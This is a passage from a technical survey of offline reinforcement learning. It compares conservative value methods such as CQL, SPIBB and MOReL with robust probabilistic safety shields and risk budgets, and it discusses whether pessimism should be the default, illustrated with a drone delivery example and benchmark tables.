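In principle a designer could lower α as data accumulate, as the theory permits. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that practical implementations either fix α, often between 1 and 10, or adjust it automatically to control the gap between the values of unsupported and supported actions. The adjustment responds to that gap and has no direct link to the number of records. (These settings are not comparable with 0.05, because α is measured in the same units as value. Multiplying all the rewards in the example by 100 would turn 0.05 into 5.)

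### Evidence that the penalty is too strong, and some repairs

CQL's early results were good enough to explain its popularity. In 2020 Kumar and colleagues tested it on D4RL, a benchmark of simulated robot tasks that scores a random policy 0 and an expert 100. CQL scored 110.5 on a dataset that mixed random and expert behaviour for a one-legged hopping robot, and none of the other methods scored above 11.1. In a medium-sized maze, it scored 61.2 and the others all scored 0.

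The worked example would matter little if a single α suited most datasets. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *ACL-QL* by training CQL with four values of α on four datasets for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The last column gives the scores for their own method, which varies the penalty for each state-action pair.

| Dataset | α = 1 | α = 5 | α = 10 | α = 20 | ACL-QL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
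| Medium and expert policies | 54.9 | 78.2 | 67.5 | 85.3 | 87.4 |
| Replay of a policy's training | 14.1 | 46.4 | 46.7 | 43.6 | 55.9 |
| Medium policy | 56.2 | 47.5 | 47.1 | 45.8 | 69.8 |
| Random policy | 28.8 | 26.1 | 21.8 | 6.8 | 28.5 |

The strongest penalty gave the best CQL score on the data that included an expert and by far the worst on random data. One would expect this from a penalty for departing from the behaviour policy, since staying close to that policy is sensible when it is an expert but not when it acts at random. Weak penalties also have problems, as the score of 14.1 shows.

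Yeom, Jo and colleagues (2024), in *Exclusively Penalized Q-learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, isolated the error in a pendulum task. In the starting state, the behaviour policy applied every permitted force equally often, while the policy under evaluation used forces close to zero. The data covered those forces well, so no penalty was necessary. CQL still undervalued them and overvalued the rest, and the error grew with the penalty weight α.

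Their repair, EPQ, multiplies the CQL penalty in each state by the average, over the actions the learned policy would take, of

min(1, c/β(a|s)),

where c is a threshold. Actions that the behaviour policy chose with a probability below c count in full, and more common ones count for less. In the two-action example, a threshold of 0.005 would cut the penalty for always taking B to a tenth, and the optimum at α = 0.05 would then always take B. The threshold still applies to a probability, so Yeom and colleagues have to lower it for larger datasets. They also reweight the data towards actions with high estimated values, which brings the comparison distribution closer to the learned policy and reduces the penalty further.

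Compared with reproduced CQL scores, EPQ raised the average from 73.7 to 85.4 on 18 locomotion datasets, from 52.5 to 71.0 on six mazes, and from 11.7 to 27.7 on eight tasks for a simulated robot hand. Most of the gain on the hand tasks came from two pen-manipulation datasets. On three of the locomotion datasets, EPQ without its reweighting still beat CQL, so the selective penalty accounts for at least part of the improvement. The comparison somewhat favours EPQ, because Yeom and colleagues report results for the best settings they tried. Finding the best settings requires running the learned policies and comparing their scores, which an offline learner cannot do.

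ACL-QL replaces the single α with two learned weights for each state-action pair, one for pushing its value down and one for pulling it up. Training keeps the values between those of ordinary Q-learning and CQL. It also penalises actions less if they look good, judged by an equal mix of the immediate reward and the return that followed. For an action outside the dataset, the judgement depends on its distance from the action recorded in the same state and on how good that recorded action was. Wu and colleagues used the same settings for all the datasets of each robot, so their comparison is fairer on this point. On the 12 locomotion datasets, ACL-QL's scores total 891, against 729 for published CQL results.

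The ablations suggest that much of ACL-QL's performance comes from ranking actions. With only the two constraints that keep values in range, it scored 42.6 on the mixed medium and expert data. Adding the term that favours better-looking actions raised the score to 84.2, and a final term that keeps the weights positive raised it to 87.4. The simulators in these tests involve little chance, and the results may not carry over to noisier environments. The method judges an action by its observed returns, so an action that succeeded once by luck would get a lighter penalty, which is the mistake that pessimism is supposed to prevent.

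More recent methods change what triggers the penalty. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Penalized Action Noise Injection* (2025) adds noise to recorded actions and lowers the training target by the squared distance from the original. The recorded action gets no penalty, however rarely the behaviour policy chose it. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) penalises only actions well outside the range that the robot can carry out, so that the network's estimates decrease beyond the data with little effect on the estimates for actions the robot might take. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses a backup with rewards from several steps. The two penalties from 2025 avoid CQL's mistake in the two-action example. But neither accounts for an action having been seen only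 once, so they protect against extrapolation better than against small samples.

### Ignoring pairs with too little data

Other methods set a threshold and treat every state-action pair that falls below it as unsupported. These methods are the closest to a shield, because a high estimated reward cannot restore an excluded action. They differ from a shield in testing whether the data provide enough information about an action, rather than whether the action is safe enough.

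Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration*, keep a pair only if its estimated share of the dataset is at least b. Their Bellman backup becomes

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ · E[max over a′ of ζ(s′,a′) · Q(s′,a′)],

where ζ is 1 for a pair they keep and 0 for any other. They assume that values are never negative, so counting a pair as 0 is the most pessimistic choice. The final policy also picks its actions after this filtering.

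The share is that of the state and action together. Some earlier methods used only the frequency with which the behaviour policy chose the action in that state. If a state occurs twice in the data, with the same action both times, that frequency is 100%, but it is based on only two records. In small test problems, Liu and colleagues found that such methods could get worse as the dataset grew, because rare states began to appear and their unreliable value estimates affected the estimates for other states. Performance recovered only once the dataset was very large.

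For the version of the algorithm that alternates between evaluating and improving a policy, the guarantee covers every comparison policy that spends at most a fraction ε of its discounted time on filtered pairs. With N transitions and discrete states, the learned policy falls short of any such policy by at most an amount of order

V_max · √log / (b · (1 − γ)³ · √N) + V_max · ε / (1 − γ),

plus terms for errors in the estimated shares and in the fitted functions. Here V_max is the largest possible value and "log" stands for a logarithmic factor. If some optimal policy almost always stays on pairs with a share above 2b, the learned policy is near-optimal, so this is a form of single-policy coverage. Raising b makes the estimates more reliable but excludes more policies from the comparison.

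For discrete problems, Liu and colleagues suggest setting b = n₀/N, which requires a fixed number of records, n₀. The first term is then proportional to √N/n₀, so the guarantee in their theorem improves as the dataset grows only if n₀ grows faster than √N. The proof may just be loose, since an estimate from a fixed number of records does not become less accurate when other pairs gain data.

In 2020, Liu and colleagues tested their filter on a pole-balancing task, using 10,000 transitions and behaviour policies that acted at random between 10% and 90% of the time. It was the only method tested that always did better than both copying the data and learning without a filter. They chose the best threshold for each method from a short list, and the best threshold for their own method was higher when the data were less varied.

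### Halting at the edge of the known region

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) builds the cut-off into a model of the environment, with transition probabilities learned from the data. A state-action pair is known if its learned probabilities are guaranteed to be within a tolerance η of the true ones, and unknown otherwise. In the model, every unknown pair leads to an extra state called HALT, where the agent stays for ever and receives a reward of −κ at every step. An ordinary planning algorithm then finds a good policy in this altered model. Yin and Wang's imaginary dead end, described earlier, works in much the same way, but Kidambi and colleagues use HALT to choose the policy.

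If κ equals the largest possible reward R_max, a policy's value in the altered model can exceed its true value only by a small error. Compared with the optimal policy, the learned policy loses at most the planning error, terms for errors in the learned model, and

2R_max/(1 − γ) · E[γ^T],

where T is the time at which the optimal policy first needs an unknown pair. More data from the same behaviour policy reduce the model errors but may leave this last term as it is. With R_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, the term is 200 if the optimal policy needs an unknown pair immediately, which is the whole range of possible values. If this happens only after 500 steps, the term is about 1.3. Near-optimality therefore requires the data to cover one optimal policy for long enough that discounting makes the rest unimportant. For discount factors of at least 0.95, Kidambi and colleagues also prove that, in the worst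 case, no offline algorithm can do better than a bound of this kind by more than a logarithmic factor.

No practical method guarantees that the probabilities learned by neural networks are accurate. Kidambi and colleagues train four networks and call a state-action pair unknown if their predictions differ by more than a threshold. An unvisited pair can then count as known if the predictions are similar enough, which lets the learner use actions that resemble those in the data. This test also weakens the guarantee, because four networks trained on the same data can make similar predictions that are all wrong.

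On 12 D4RL datasets in 2020, MOReL averaged 64.4, against 54.9 for CQL and 36.6 for MOPO. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes MOReL and MOPO as similar algorithms that differ mainly in that MOReL cuts off unknown state-action pairs, while MOPO subtracts a penalty from the reward. Their implementations differ too, so the scores alone do not prove that the cut-off is better. Comparing MOReL with the same planner without the cut-off is more informative. The policy trained without it at first did about as well as those of earlier offline methods, but on three of the four robots it could deteriorate quickly after a few hundred rounds of improvement, while MOReL kept improving almost steadily.

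The device is still in use. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends a simulated path when it reaches an unreliable state-action pair, which is equivalent to sending the agent to a halting state with a reward of 0. As with the frequency-based model of Galesloot and colleagues, this is pessimistic only if continuing would have earned a positive return.

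### Falling back on the behaviour policy

A learner can also keep the behaviour policy's action probabilities where data are scarce. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017) call this method SPIBB in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*. They assume the behaviour policy is known and use it as the baseline. If the count n(s,a) is below a threshold N∧, the new policy takes action a in state s with the same probability as the baseline. It gives the remaining probability in each state to the action with the highest estimated value among those with enough data.

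Suppose the threshold for the drone is 200 records, so the gap, with its original 100, falls short. A learner using Liu and colleagues' filter would drop the gap and always go round. SPIBB would keep flying the gap on one flight in ten, as the pilots did. SPIBB is safe in the sense that it changes the old policy only where there are enough records to judge the change, but it also keeps any bad habits that have few records behind them.

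Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy is worse than the baseline by at most

4V_max/(1 − γ) · sqrt((2/N∧) · log(2SA·2^S/δ))

minus the improvement that the estimated model predicts. No coverage condition is necessary, since a learner with no data simply keeps the baseline. Earlier bounds depended on the worst-estimated pair in the whole problem, and in all the experiments of Laroche and colleagues this would have made them useless. In SPIBB the designer sets N∧, and pairs that fall short cannot spoil the guarantee. Finding a near-optimal policy is another matter. For that, the dataset needs at least N∧ records of the good actions, and also of any bad actions that the baseline takes often enough to matter.

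The theory asks for very large thresholds. Laroche and colleagues start from a formula for the number of records that would keep the loss below ζ if every pair had that many:

8V_max²/(ζ²(1 − γ)²) · log(2SA·2^S/δ).

For 25 states, four actions, a discount factor of 0.95, V_max = 1, ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the theorem requires about 8.2 million records of each state-action pair. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019), which replaces the sharp cut-off with a more gradual one, uses a threshold of 10 in its experiments because that seemed the best compromise. At such a low threshold, the evidence for safety comes almost entirely from experiments rather than from the theorem.

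Laroche and colleagues also tried a variant that may take a rarely recorded action less often than the baseline did, but never more often. In the drone example, this variant could stop flying the gap. The proof of safe improvement does not cover the variant, but in their experiments it was safer than the original and earned more reward in most cases. Always copying the baseline on rare pairs may therefore be more cautious than necessary, at least when the baseline's rare actions tend to be poor.

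The baseline is often unknown, as with doctors' treatment decisions. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) proves safety bounds for a version that estimates the baseline from the same data. But Liu and colleagues construct a small problem in which this version often fails on moderately sized datasets, because the estimated baseline is unreliable in rare states.

All these methods treat an unvisited pair as a gap in the data, but they handle it differently. The table shows how each handles it without the known graph; a shield that has the graph can allow the drone to wait in the yard. The row for pessimistic value iteration applies when each pair has its own count.

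| Method | What the method does to an unvisited pair | Whether the learned policy can choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic value iteration | Subtracts a penalty as large as anything the pair could earn, which leaves a value of 0 | Only if no other action in the state has a value above 0 |
| CQL | Pushes the value down, with no recorded outcome to hold it up | Not in a table; a neural network may still overvalue it if α is small |
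| EPQ | Pushes the value down as CQL does, but less if the policy's usual actions in that state are common in the data | As for CQL |
| ACL-QL | Pushes the value down by a learned amount, which is smaller near recorded actions that did well | Yes, if it is close to such an action |
| Filter of Liu and colleagues | Counts the value as 0 and leaves the pair out of the choice | Only if no action in the state has enough data |
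| MOReL | Sends the agent to HALT, unless the learned models agree about the pair | Yes, if the models agree; otherwise only when the alternatives look as bad |
| SPIBB | Copies the baseline's probability | Exactly as often as the baseline would |
| SPIBB variant without the guarantee | Uses the baseline's probability as an upper limit | At most as often as the baseline would |

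## The case for shields that assume the worst

A robust shield blocks an action if it is too likely to end badly under the worst transition probabilities consistent with the data. This test can give a different result from the last section's record-counting rules for an unvisited state-action pair, because a robust shield can allow an untried action if every possible outcome is harmless. Galesloot and colleagues built what they believe is the first probabilistic shield for offline learning, and their construction shows when a shield can allow such an action.

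### From counts to allowed actions

The method needs a dataset, a list of unsafe states, a list of target states and the known graph. It uses Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound over the transitions in the graph to turn the counts from the dataset into intervals around the estimated transition probabilities. It then limits each interval to values between ξ and 1, where ξ is a tiny positive number (10⁻⁸ in the experiments). The lower limit is above zero because every transition in the graph is known to be possible.

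The next step computes the worst-case chance of reaching a target without first entering an unsafe state. Let V be 1 at targets and 0 at unsafe states. Everywhere else,

Q(s,a) = min Σ T(s′|s,a) · V(s′), and V(s) = the largest Q(s,a) over the actions a,

where the minimum is over all transition probabilities T that lie in the intervals and sum to one. Finding this minimum is easy. Each successor first gets the lower end of its interval, and the remaining probability goes to the least safe successors first, up to the upper ends of their intervals. A program repeats this robust Bellman backup until the values settle, starting from 0 in every state that is not a target. Starting from 1 would give a wrong answer for the drone, because waiting leads back to the yard and a value of 1 there would confirm itself for ever.

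Finally, the shield allows action a in state s if Q(s,a) > 1 − θ.

To illustrate the rule, we can add one more route out of the depot, along a river. On this route the drone reaches the yard or, in a strong headwind, returns to the depot, but it never crashes. No pilot has tried it. The table uses the original 1,000 flights, with 882 successes in 900 yard crossings and 90 in 100 flights through the gap, and divides δ = 0.05 among the ten transitions in the graph.

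| State and action | Records | True chance of a safe delivery | Worst-case chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot, go round | 900 | 0.98 | 0.922 |
| Depot, gap | 100 | 0.90 | 0.727 |
| Depot, roofs | 0 | 0.60 | almost 0 |
| Depot, river | 0 | 0.98 | 0.922 |
| Yard, cross | 900 | 0.98 | 0.922 |
| Yard, wait | 0 | 0.98 | 0.922 |

With θ = 0.1, the shield blocks the gap and the roofs and allows everything else. With θ = 0.2, it still blocks the gap, although the gap's true risk is half of what the specification permits. The shield would need about 300 flights at the same success rate to allow that route. With θ = 0.05, the shield blocks every action in both states, and certifying the yard crossing would take about 3,300 crossings.

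Galesloot and colleagues assume in their theory that every state has at least one action that passes. In practice, when a state has none, the shield finds the action with the highest worst-case chance and allows every action whose worst-case chance is within a tolerance κ of that value. With θ = 0.05 and κ = 0.05, the drone could therefore still go round or follow the river, but without the guarantee.

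The fallback can make the shield least restrictive where the data are poorest. In a state with no data, if every action might lead straight to disaster, the worst-case chances of staying safe are all close to 0. Every action is then within κ of the best, so the shield blocks nothing. Brorholt and colleagues, whose online shield uses the same fallback, found that their robust version relied on it for most decisions before its first update.

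### Actions that nobody has tried

For an unvisited pair, every interval runs from ξ to 1. The worst case puts nearly all the probability on the least safe successor, so

Q(s,a) ≈ the smallest V(s′) among the possible successors.

An action passes if all its possible successors are safe enough, and fails otherwise. The route over the river passes whenever going round does, because its worst outcome is a return to the depot, where the drone can still go round. The route over the roofs fails because the drone could crash. Pessimistic value iteration, which uses only the counts, would give both routes a value of 0.

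Without the graph, this leniency disappears. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use Clopper–Pearson intervals. If an action has no records, its interval for the probability of reaching each state in the model, including the crash, runs from 0 to 1. In the worst case, the drone can then go straight to a crash from the river, or from waiting a moment in the yard. An untried action therefore fails for any θ below 1 if the model contains an unsafe state.

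Without the graph, even a well-tested action can't be assumed safe, since no number of safe trials can rule out a rare crash. In a task with no fixed end, a small risk at every step makes an eventual crash almost certain, so the worst-case probability of never crashing would be close to 0. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prevent this by assuming that every possible transition has a probability of at least p_min. Once the lower ends of the intervals for the observed successors sum to more than 1 − p_min, the remaining probability is too small for another successor to exist.

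With the formula and an overall confidence of 0.95, 900 safe trips round the buildings rule out a hidden transition only if p_min is at least about 0.009. If p_min is 0.001, ruling one out takes about 8,250 trips. Assuming a value for p_min doesn't help with an unvisited state-action pair, which has no observed successors.

### Why the allowed actions are safe

The proof that the shield of Galesloot and colleagues allows only safe actions has three steps:

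1. By Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, all the true transition probabilities lie inside their intervals at once, with probability at least 1 − δ.
2. When they do, the true MDP is one of the models over which the backup takes its minimum. The worst-case chance Q(s,a) therefore cannot exceed the true chance P(s,a).
3. An allowed action has Q(s,a) > 1 − θ, so its true chance is above 1 − θ as well.

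The same event covers every state and action, so with probability at least 1 − δ the shield makes no unsafe exception anywhere, provided that it never uses the fallback. The argument doesn't require the data to cover any policy, and poor data only make the shield block more actions. A blocked action may still be safe, as with the gap at θ = 0.2.

The first step is weaker in the implementation because Galesloot and colleagues centre the intervals on an estimate that mixes the observed frequency with a prior. The prior acts like a few imaginary records of every successor. Hoeffding's inequality applies to intervals centred on the observed frequency alone, so strictly the proof does not cover theirs. The difference matters most when there are few real records.

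### Shielded learning on four benchmarks

A shield does not determine which of the allowed actions to take, so Galesloot and colleagues combine theirs with two offline learners. One is SPIBB, which copies the behaviour policy on state-action pairs with few records. Their version first shields the behaviour policy by setting the probability of each blocked action to zero and dividing the removed probability equally among the allowed actions in that state. SPIBB then runs as usual, except that it can never move probability to a blocked action.

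With θ = 0.1, the drone no longer flies the gap, as the pilots did on one flight in ten. Half of those flights would go round instead, and half would follow the river, which no pilot has tried. The shield certifies that the river route is safe but gives no guarantee about its reward. The usual SPIBB guarantee now holds relative to the shielded behaviour policy: the new policy is approximately at least as good as that one, which may earn less than the original behaviour policy.

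The other learner is DUIPI, an older method that subtracts a multiple of the estimated standard deviation from each action's value. The shielded version sets the value of every blocked action to minus infinity.

Galesloot and colleagues tested both learners, with and without the shield, on four problems:

| Benchmark | Task | States | θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random MDPs | Reach a goal and avoid five traps | 50 | 0.2 |
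| Wet Chicken | Keep a boat near a waterfall without going over | 26 | 0.2 |
| Frozen Lake | Cross slippery ice without falling into a hole | 64 | 0.2 |
| Pacman | Cross a maze with two randomly moving ghosts | about 118,000 | 0.01 |

Each experiment ran 1,000 times, each time with a fresh dataset, and was scored by the average return over all runs and over the worst ten. With small datasets, the shielded learners did better than the unshielded ones on both measures, and the gain was generally larger in the worst runs. In Pacman, the worst ten shielded runs had a higher average return than the full set of unshielded runs at every dataset size. With large datasets, shielded and unshielded learners mostly reached similar returns, so on these problems the shield did not stop the learners from finding near-optimal policies.

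On Frozen Lake with little data, the shielded learners produced policies that avoided the holes but never reached the goal, with a return just above zero. The unshielded learners also missed the goal, and they fell into holes. The shield may have worked here even with tiny datasets because the graph was known. The shield needs no records to allow a step if every possible slip ends on solid ice and those states are themselves safe.

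A policy that never reaches the goal violates the Frozen Lake specification, but the shield permits it for the same reason that it lets the drone wait forever.

These benchmarks suit shields. Unsafe states have negative rewards and all other states have zero or positive rewards, so avoiding unsafe states also raises the return. The behaviour policies acted at random half the time (95% in Wet Chicken), so the data cover many actions and include plenty of bad behaviour for a shield to remove. Only the shielded learners used the graph and the list of unsafe states, so some of their gain may come from this extra knowledge rather than from pessimism.

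Galesloot and colleagues note a problem with using the same θ for all dataset sizes. In some benchmarks, the shielded behaviour policy got worse as the dataset grew, because narrower intervals let more actions through, including some that the wider intervals had correctly blocked. The researchers had chosen θ to work well on small datasets, where the worst-case estimates are far too pessimistic and a generous threshold compensates. But a threshold tuned this way no longer represents the acceptable risk. If the acceptable risk of falling into a hole is 5%, a shield with θ = 0.2 will allow too much risk once it has enough data to be accurate.

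A shield that assumes the worst can block actions with high rewards and a small risk of failure, which leads to worse policies, particularly if θ and the confidence level are badly chosen. Part of that loss comes from the specification, and the rest comes from the width of the intervals.

### Risks that add up

A shield that checks each state separately ignores the risks the agent has already taken. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) give a small example with known probabilities in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*. The agent passes through three stages. At each of the first two, it can choose a harmless action or one with a 10% chance of disaster. The last stage has an unavoidable 10% chance of disaster.

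Suppose the limit is 20%. Taking the first risk and then playing safe gives a total risk of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19%, so a rule that checks each state separately allows it. At the second stage, the total risk from there on is again 19%, so the rule allows the second risk too. An agent that takes both risks has a 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% chance of disaster.

Heck and colleagues prove that a shield needs more than a record of the risks taken so far. For any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP with five states in which no shield that uses only the history and the agent's current choice can make every policy safe and also leave every safe policy unchanged. In their proof, a coin toss sends the agent into one of two states, each with a harmless action and a fatal one, and the limit is 50%. A policy can take the fatal action in one of the two states and stay within the limit, but not in both.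 When the agent chooses the fatal action in one state, the shield cannot determine whether the policy is safe, because that depends on what the agent would have done in the other state.

### A risk budget for the whole run

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues get round this obstacle by making the agent commit itself in advance. Let β(s) be an upper bound on the risk that remains from state s if the agent acts as safely as possible and the transition probabilities are the worst that the intervals allow. The run starts with a budget equal to θ. At each step:

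1. The agent proposes an action, or a lottery over actions, together with a budget v(s′) for every possible next state. No budget may be lower than β(s′).
2. The shield accepts the proposal if the average of the next budgets, under the worst transition probabilities, is at most the current budget.
3. The environment moves to some state s′, and the run continues with the budget v(s′).

Since β is 1 at an unsafe state, the budget there must be 1. The average budget never rises above θ, so the probability that the run ends in an unsafe state is at most θ. In the coin-toss example, the agent must divide its budget between the two states before the toss. It can give either state a budget of 1, but then the other gets 0.

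In the three-stage example with a limit of 20%, an agent that takes the first risk and survives has a budget of 0.111 left, because 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.111 = 0.2. The second risk requires 0.19, so the shield no longer allows the agent to take it for certain, but does allow it to choose at random and take the risk about 12% of the time.

Budgets can also permit actions that a check on each state would block. For the drone with θ = 0.05, the Clopper–Pearson intervals put the worst-case risk at 3.7% for crossing the yard and 21% for flying through the gap. A shield that checks each state separately would always block the gap. With a budget, the drone can fly through the gap on about 7% of its flights and cross the yard on the rest, for an overall worst-case risk of 5%. That is acceptable if the limit is meant to control the total number of crashes, but a passenger on one of the flights through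 the gap might object.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that this shield is sound on the learned robust model, meaning that every policy it accepts meets the specification under all the transition probabilities in the model. They also prove that it is optimal if β is exact, meaning that for every policy that is safe in this sense, the shield accepts one that earns at least as much reward. An approximate β reduces the reward somewhat, and the theorem bounds the reduction. When the intervals contain the true probabilities, the shield is also sound on the true MDP. The agent always has at least one acceptable action, so the shield needs no fallback.

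To start, a budget shield requires only that β at the initial state is at most θ. This is weaker than the assumption of Galesloot and colleagues that every state has an action that passes. A budget shield can still work when part of the environment is dangerous and poorly recorded, if the agent can mostly avoid that part. But if β at the initial state exceeds θ, there is no shield.

### How much reward the budget shield can lose

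Safety on the true MDP holds at any sample size. Closeness to the best safe policy depends on the data, and Theorem 4 of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues bounds the gap. With rewards between −Z and Z and a discount factor γ, the best policy the shield accepts loses at most

2Z/(1 − γ) · min over T of [ε_β + γ^T + (T·d + D)/(m + T·d + D)]

compared with any policy that is safe on the true MDP. In this formula:

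- d is the largest distance, over all state-action pairs, between the true transition probabilities and any others that the intervals allow. Distance here means total variation, the most by which two distributions can disagree about the chance of any event.
- D is the largest difference between the smallest achievable risk in the learned robust model and in the true MDP.
- m is the slack, the amount by which some policy stays below the limit θ even in the worst case.
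- ε_β comes from using an approximate β and is zero if β is exact.

The bound separates three sources of loss: the approximation of β, the mismatch between the learned model and the true one, and a switch to a safer policy. The last two arise because the proof constructs a policy that follows any truly safe policy for T steps, then switches to one that is safe in the worst case. The switch loses the reward the original policy would have earned afterward, which discounting scales by γ^T. During the first T steps, model error can add up to T·d + D to the apparent risk. To bring the risk back under the limit, the constructed policy uses the worst-case-safe policy from the start in a fraction (T·d + D)/(m + T·d + D) of runs. A larger T reduces the loss from switching but increases the loss from model error.

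As the intervals shrink, d and D go to zero and T can grow, so with an exact β the loss vanishes in the limit. At realistic sample sizes, however, the bound is weak. The factor in front is the whole range of possible returns, so the bracket has to be well below 1 for the bound to be useful. With γ = 0.99, a slack of 0.05, d = 0.0001 and the other errors set to zero, the bracket is still about 0.41 at the best choice of T. Estimating a probability of one half precisely enough for that value of d takes hundreds of millions of records. And because d is a maximum over all pairs, a single unvisited pair with several possible outcomes can make the bound useless, even if no good policy would ever visit it.

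For undiscounted tasks, the expected time until the run settles into a safe or failed state replaces T. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' general estimate of this time grows exponentially with the number of states.

### Tests with 10 to 20,000 samples per pair

The experiments are more encouraging than the bound. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues used two versions each of three environments: a media player that must limit its use of a fast download mode, a grid with bombs, and Pacman with a ghost. One safety formula for the grid requires the agent to reach a medic within ten steps of touching a bomb and stay there for one more step. They drew between 10 and 20,000 samples of every state-action pair from a simulator, built a shield with an overall confidence of 0.95, and trained an agent with the shield in place.

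The robust shields met the required safety level in every environment where one could be built. With few samples, the agents were much safer than necessary and earned less. With more samples, their returns approached those under a shield built from the true probabilities. In the slippery version of Pacman, the smallest samples left the intervals so wide that no shield could meet the specification, even though it required safety only half the time. Shields built without a known graph also needed enough samples to rule out hidden transitions.

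They also tested a shield that treats the observed frequencies as exact. Agents behind this shield often earned high returns, but with small and moderate samples they frequently fell below the required level of safety. In the drone example, ten flights through the gap have a 35% chance of including no crash, and a shield based on frequencies would then put the risk at zero and allow the gap for any θ. The Clopper–Pearson interval, with the same confidence as before, would still include risks as high as 45%. Training makes this worse, because an agent seeking reward tends to find the routes whose risk the frequencies understate. Jin and colleagues' spurious correlation arises in the same way, except that their agent is misled by overestimated rewards rather than underestimated risks.

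This comparison is the best evidence so far that a shield learned from data also needs the worst-case assumption, but it is a limited test of offline learning. The simulator supplied the same number of samples for every pair, whereas a behaviour policy usually leaves many pairs unvisited. Four of the six specifications required safety only half the time. Each evaluation used 15 episodes, too few to tell 99% safety from 95%, so for the strictest specification the theorem is stronger support than the measurements.

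### Continuous and unknown dynamics

Counting records is impossible if states are continuous. In *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics*, Reed and Lahijanian (2024) instead pass the inputs through a neural network to a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an error estimate with each prediction. They divide the state space into small regions and build an interval MDP with one state per region. Its intervals allow for prediction error, noise in the system and differences between points in the same region. The guarantee requires bounded noise and assumptions about how smooth the unknown dynamics are.

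Their shield is stricter than the other two. It removes actions until even the most dangerous remaining policy stays within the limit under the worst-case probabilities. An agent can then combine the allowed actions in any way without tracking a budget. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues call such shields sound but overly conservative.

In 2024, Reed and Lahijanian tested the method on a simulated Earth-observing satellite with 125,000 data points for each mode of operation. The specification was to stay safe for the next two one-minute steps, with a risk of failure below 5%. The shield could guarantee this from 59.6% of the regions. All 1,000 shielded satellites survived ten orbits under a policy that chose actions at random, and all the unshielded ones failed well before the end. This result does not follow from the guarantee, because a 5% limit on the risk over two minutes implies almost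 nothing about ten orbits. When Reed and Lahijanian changed the specification to staying safe for all time, the algorithm found no safe action anywhere.

Later work has tried to allow some of the actions that worst-case shields block. *Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs* (Huynh, Parker and Feng, 2025) uses optimisation to keep as many state-action pairs as possible while the specification still holds for every probability in the intervals. The method handles models with hundreds of thousands of states and keeps substantially more actions than a single robust policy does. It takes the intervals as given, so allowing an action that fails only because its intervals are too wide still requires more data.

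## The case against pessimism as the default

The theorems supporting lower confidence bounds guarantee good results when the data cover a good policy, but they do not show that a less cautious rule would do worse. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that, on bandits, a greedy rule and even an optimistic one are about as good as a pessimistic one by the usual worst-case standard.

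### Three rules with the same worst case

In their setting, the dataset contains n_i independent rewards from each of k arms, with at least one from every arm. The true means μ_i lie between 0 and 1, and the noise has at most the spread of a normal distribution with variance 1. The learner picks one arm, once. Its loss is the best mean minus the mean of the arm it picks, averaged over possible datasets with the same counts. Xiao and colleagues study rules that pick the arm with the highest index

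μ̂_i + α/√n_i,

where μ̂_i is the arm's average reward in the data. Let β = sqrt(2 log(k/δ)), which is large enough that every average is probably within β/√n_i of the true mean. Setting α = −β gives the lower confidence bound, α = 0 gives the greedy rule, and α = β gives the upper confidence bound that many online learners use to explore.

For a suitable δ, every rule with α between −β and β loses at most

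12 · sqrt(log(k/δ)/n_min),

where n_min is the smallest count. The proof is short. If every average is within β/√n_i of its mean, the adjustment adds at most the same amount again, so no index is off by more than 2β/√n_min. The arm with the highest index is then at most 4β/√n_min worse than the best arm, whatever the sign of α. Xiao and colleagues also prove that every possible rule loses at least a constant times 1/√n_min on some bandit with the same counts. All these rules are therefore minimax optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

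This objection to pessimism is weaker than it may seem, because the bound depends entirely on the arm with the fewest records. With two arms, the bound falls below 1, the largest possible loss, only if both have more than about 200 records. If either has fewer, the theorem doesn't distinguish between the rules because it guarantees nothing for any of them.

The rules can still behave very differently on a particular problem. Suppose action A has 10,000 records and a mean of 0.5, while action B has four records and a mean of either 0.1 or 0.9. With δ = 0.05, the adjustment is 0.03 for A and 1.36 for B. The average losses are:

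| True mean of B | Pessimistic rule | Greedy rule | Optimistic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | below 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| 0.9 | 0.39 | 0.08 | below 0.001 |

The pessimist nearly always takes A and the optimist nearly always takes B, so the four records of B hardly affect either choice.

More generally, the pessimistic rule does well if at least one good arm has many records. Jiang and Xie also use this condition, called single-policy coverage, to justify pessimism. The optimistic rule does well if every arm worse than some good arm has many records. The greedy rule needs many records of both a good arm and every arm worse than it.

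Defenders of pessimism can first reply that optimism does better only if the behaviour policy tried the bad arms and neglected the good ones. Xiao and colleagues calculate how often that would happen if the arms with plenty of data were chosen at random. With ten arms, five of them well recorded, pessimism has the better bound in at least 99.6% of cases. With two arms, one of them well recorded, the guaranteed share is only 50%. In their 2021 simulations, the share of problems on which pessimism did best approached 100% as the number of arms grew. Real behaviour policies often favour actions that somebody had reason to think were good, which should help pessimism further.

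Xiao and colleagues also prove that for any rule, there are bandits on which some other minimax-optimal rule loses less, by a factor that grows without limit as the data accumulate. The proof uses a pair of bandits much like those in the table. Greedy is the best compromise between the two, but on each bandit, a rule that favors the better arm loses less. They conclude that there is no well-defined theoretical standard for choosing between reasonable rules.

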